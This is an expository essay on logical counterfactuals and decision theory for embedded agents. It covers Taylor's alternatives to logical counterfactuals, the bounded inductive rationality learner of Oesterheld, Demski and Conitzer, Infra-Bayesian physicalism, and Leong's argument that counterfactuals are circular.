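An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) has to suppose something impossible, for example that a program which in fact outputs "$1" outputs "$100" instead. The philosopher Timothy Williamson notes in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that, on the orthodox account of counterfactuals, every claim about what would follow from an impossible supposition is true. If whales could not have been fish, it is true that they would behave differently if they were fish, and also true that they would behave the same. By the same rule, it is true that the agent would get $100 if her program output "$100", and also true that she would get nothing if it did.

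Taylor (2020), in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, thinks that no good account of such suppositions exists. She also thinks that any account could support only limited reasoning, since anyone who reasons about an incoherent world for long enough will reach a contradiction. She offers two replacements.

According to the first, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While the agent is deciding, she doesn't know what she will do, and her alternatives are just the possibilities this uncertainty leaves open. She believes that if she takes the $1 she gets $1, and if she takes the $100 she gets $100, so she takes the $100. These beliefs are ordinary conditionals rather than counterfactuals. A comment under *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* illustrates the difference with Kennedy's assassination. "If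 Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is true, since somebody killed him, but it doesn't follow that someone else would have if Oswald hadn't.

The agent can choose this way only while she is uncertain what she will do. If she works out that she will take the $1, she has the same trouble as the agent in the five-and-ten problem. Taylor says nonrealists probably need something like the chicken rule to prevent this, and concedes that Troll Bridge is then a problem for them.

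Her second replacement is policy-dependent source code. When the agent considers taking the $100, she supposes that she has a different program, one that takes it. Such a program could exist, so she can reason about it indefinitely without contradicting herself. Schwarz makes a very similar suggestion, that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he attributes the impossible supposition to the assumption that an agent who follows FDT holds fixed her knowledge that she follows it.

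Many different programs would make the agent take the $100. Taylor accepts that her theory doesn't determine which one to suppose, though she says that in most decision problems it makes no difference. One natural choice is the program most like the agent's own, with a single exception added for this case. But suppose that the agent's program is 100 lines long, and that an inspector fines any agent $150 if her program is longer than 100 lines. If the agent's program had one more line for the exception, she would take the $100, pay the fine, and lose $50 overall. If she instead had a new program of ten lines that took the $100, she would keep all of it. Whether taking the $100 is better than taking the $1 therefore depends on which program she supposes she has.

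### Promises and tests

Another approach lets the agent learn from experience. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), the agent makes an endless series of decisions. In each round, it chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward within fixed limits. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options the agent doesn't choose.

In each round, the agent also estimates the reward it is about to get. It compares its estimate with a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend one option and "promise" (predict) a reward for taking it. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two conditions:

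1. It does not overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. It covers every hypothesis. A hypothesis may promise more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds only if the agent has tested it, by taking the option it recommends, and the tests went badly. More exactly, the hypothesis's record, which is the total of rewards minus promises over those tests, must fall without limit across the rounds in which it promises more.

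Suppose that every round offers the same choice between $1 and $100, and that the upper limit on rewards is $200.

| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promises | Change in its record at each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate about the larger sum | $100 | $100 | 0 |
| Accurate about the smaller sum | $1 | $1 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | $1 | $200 | −199 |

An agent that always takes the $1 and always expects $1 meets the first condition but not the second. In every round, the first hypothesis in the table predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, and its record stays at zero whether or not the agent tests it. An agent that meets both conditions therefore can't keep expecting less than $100. Since it also doesn't overestimate, it must earn $100 on average, which requires taking the $100 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

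The main guarantee generalises this argument. Suppose that each round contains an option that gives a reward of at least L when the agent takes it, where L may change from round to round, and that an efficient program can identify the option and calculate L. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L.

The criterion also avoids the spurious proof that misled the agent in the five-and-ten problem. A hypothesis promises a reward only for the option it recommends, so one that recommends the $1 cannot also predict a low reward for taking the $100. An agent that has never taken the $100 also has no record that would justify rejecting a hypothesis that recommends it.

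Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, which shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit.

Once the first hypothesis has enough wealth to bid its full $100, the exaggerated one must save about $100 to win. It then loses nearly all of that, because it receives only $1. With the paper's example allowance, if the exaggerated hypothesis is second on the list, each test comes roughly seven times as late as the one before. The agent never stops testing, but its average loss per round from testing keeps shrinking.

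### What the learner doesn't need to know

Leaving out the rewards of untaken options helps when those rewards depend on what the agent chooses. In one of the paper's examples, rescaled to dollars, the agent can take $50 or a box. The box pays $100 if the agent's program chooses the $50, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew everything, including its own choice, would contradict itself. If it knew it would take the $50, it would know the box was worth more and take the box instead, and if it knew it would take the box, it would take the $50. The learner considers only the rewards it receives, and it gets nothing whenever it tries the box, so it settles on the $50.

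Theories of learning often call such missed rewards "regret" and require the average regret to shrink to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues argue against this requirement with a version of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first option pays 25 + 50p dollars, and the second pays 25p dollars more.

| Policy | What it earns | What the other option would have paid | Regret |
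|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | $75 | $100 | $25 |
| Always the second | $25 | $25 | $0 |

Minimising regret means always taking the second option and earning $50 less. Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) might say that the second option is still the rational one, as they do in the original problem. The learner chooses as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends in such cases, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

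The theory takes the options as given. Each round has a finite set of them, described in some language, and the agent can always carry out the one it chooses. But the set can differ between rounds, and the agent doesn't have to go through all of it. The player of the text-adventure game has no list of commands, but it would be enough for some hypothesis to propose a good command and make a promise about it. The rules of the game would still have to determine what counts as a command, and the guarantee covers only options that an efficient program can find.

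The theory also has drawbacks. The agent does well only in the long run, so the theory gives little guidance on a single choice between $1 and $100. The agent considers only the current round's reward and ignores the later effects of its choice. Like AIXI, it must be harder to compute than its hypotheses, though here the gap can be very small. It must also keep testing hypotheses that predict higher rewards than it expects, including one that recommends jumping off a cliff. AIXI's initial weights could keep it from ever jumping, but this agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis until it has jumped. The theory assumes that another round will follow.

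### Which computations does the universe run?

The learner still has an output channel, since something carries out the option it selects. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to remove this channel too. Their agent's hypotheses describe the physical state of the world together with the results of computations, without labeling any part of the physical state "input" or "output". Different hypotheses can describe physical states in different terms. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running, and the agent finds its place in the universe by looking for where its own program runs.

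A calculator and a rock illustrate the idea behind the bridge transform. Suppose an agent doesn't know the product of two large numbers. In its model, the calculator's display would depend on whether the product was 7,336 or 7,338, but the rock would be the same either way. So only the calculator carries information about the product.

This works only if the agent treats the result as open. If it were certain that 2 + 2 = 4, no physical state could distinguish that result from any other, and the universe would seem to be computing 2 + 2 everywhere. For ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform implies, more or less, that every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which can give some matters a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The agent rates each policy by the worst case in that range.

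The agent has to be uncertain about its own future behaviour in the same way. Suppose it hypothesizes that a machine in the room runs the agent's program and hands over whichever sum the program names. The agent compares the worst possibility for each output, without assigning a probability to either output. The worst possibility in which its program outputs "$100" pays $100, and the worst in which it outputs "$1" pays $1, so the agent chooses "$100".

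This answers several of dxu's complaints. A hypothesis can describe a fire that destroys the machine, after which the universe no longer runs the agent's program there. If a second machine runs the same program, the agent's choice applies to both, much as in updateless decision theory (UDT), and the agent doesn't have to decide which machine is "I".

But the agent's program now largely determines its alternatives, as the channels did before. The agent must know which program it is and what that program can output, and it compares those possible outputs. An engineer can no longer find the agent's boundary by looking at the hardware, because the boundary separates one computation from everything else.

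The theory also restricts what the agent can want. Under its monotonicity principle, roughly, running one more computation can never make things worse, but many people would prefer a world in which nobody simulates someone in agony. About a year later, in a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every known solution requires accepting something philosophically strange. Kosoy reported little progress on the open problems but no new ones, and still considered the theory the best guess about how an agent could reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

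### Leong's circle

Chris Leong doubts that anyone can explain counterfactuals without using them, and he ran an essay contest on the question. The explanation becomes circular when we ask why an agent should use one account of counterfactuals rather than another. A natural answer is that agents would make better choices if they used the first, which is itself a counterfactual claim.

Taylor prefers to start from an agent's ability to choose. Suppose one theory says that all swans are white, and another says that all are white except some black ones on a certain lake. If nobody ever visits the lake, the theories agree about everything anyone observes. To say that they disagree, we have to say what someone would see if she went there, and Taylor thinks this presupposes that she can choose where to look. Leong replied that it presupposes only the conditional itself, because a person whose whole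 life was determined in advance could still understand what she would have seen at the lake, even if she was never going to go there.

Taylor also argued that a theory of decisions has no point unless agents really have choices, because otherwise an agent could score each action but could not in any sense act on the scores. Leong thinks it is enough for the agent to model its situation as though it had choices, just as someone can round every number to simplify a calculation without believing that the numbers are whole. In his view, our stories about alternatives are still not arbitrary, because they rest on instincts that evolution has shaped.

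An agent can choose well even if Leong is right that nobody can define "would" in terms that don't already involve it. The hotel guest who tries the switches learns which one works the bathroom light without defining the word. The criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues depends only on the options the agent took, the promises it heard and the rewards it received, so an agent could meet it without even having a concept of what would have happened otherwise.

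The circle is harder to avoid for someone who designs such an agent. To prefer this learner to one that always takes the $1, she has to compare what each would earn if she built it, so she has a set of alternatives even if her machine's options change from round to round. Stuart Russell and colleagues make this set explicit in their theory of bounded optimality, where the designer looks for the best program in a given set. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the designer may then face the same paradoxes about her own choice.
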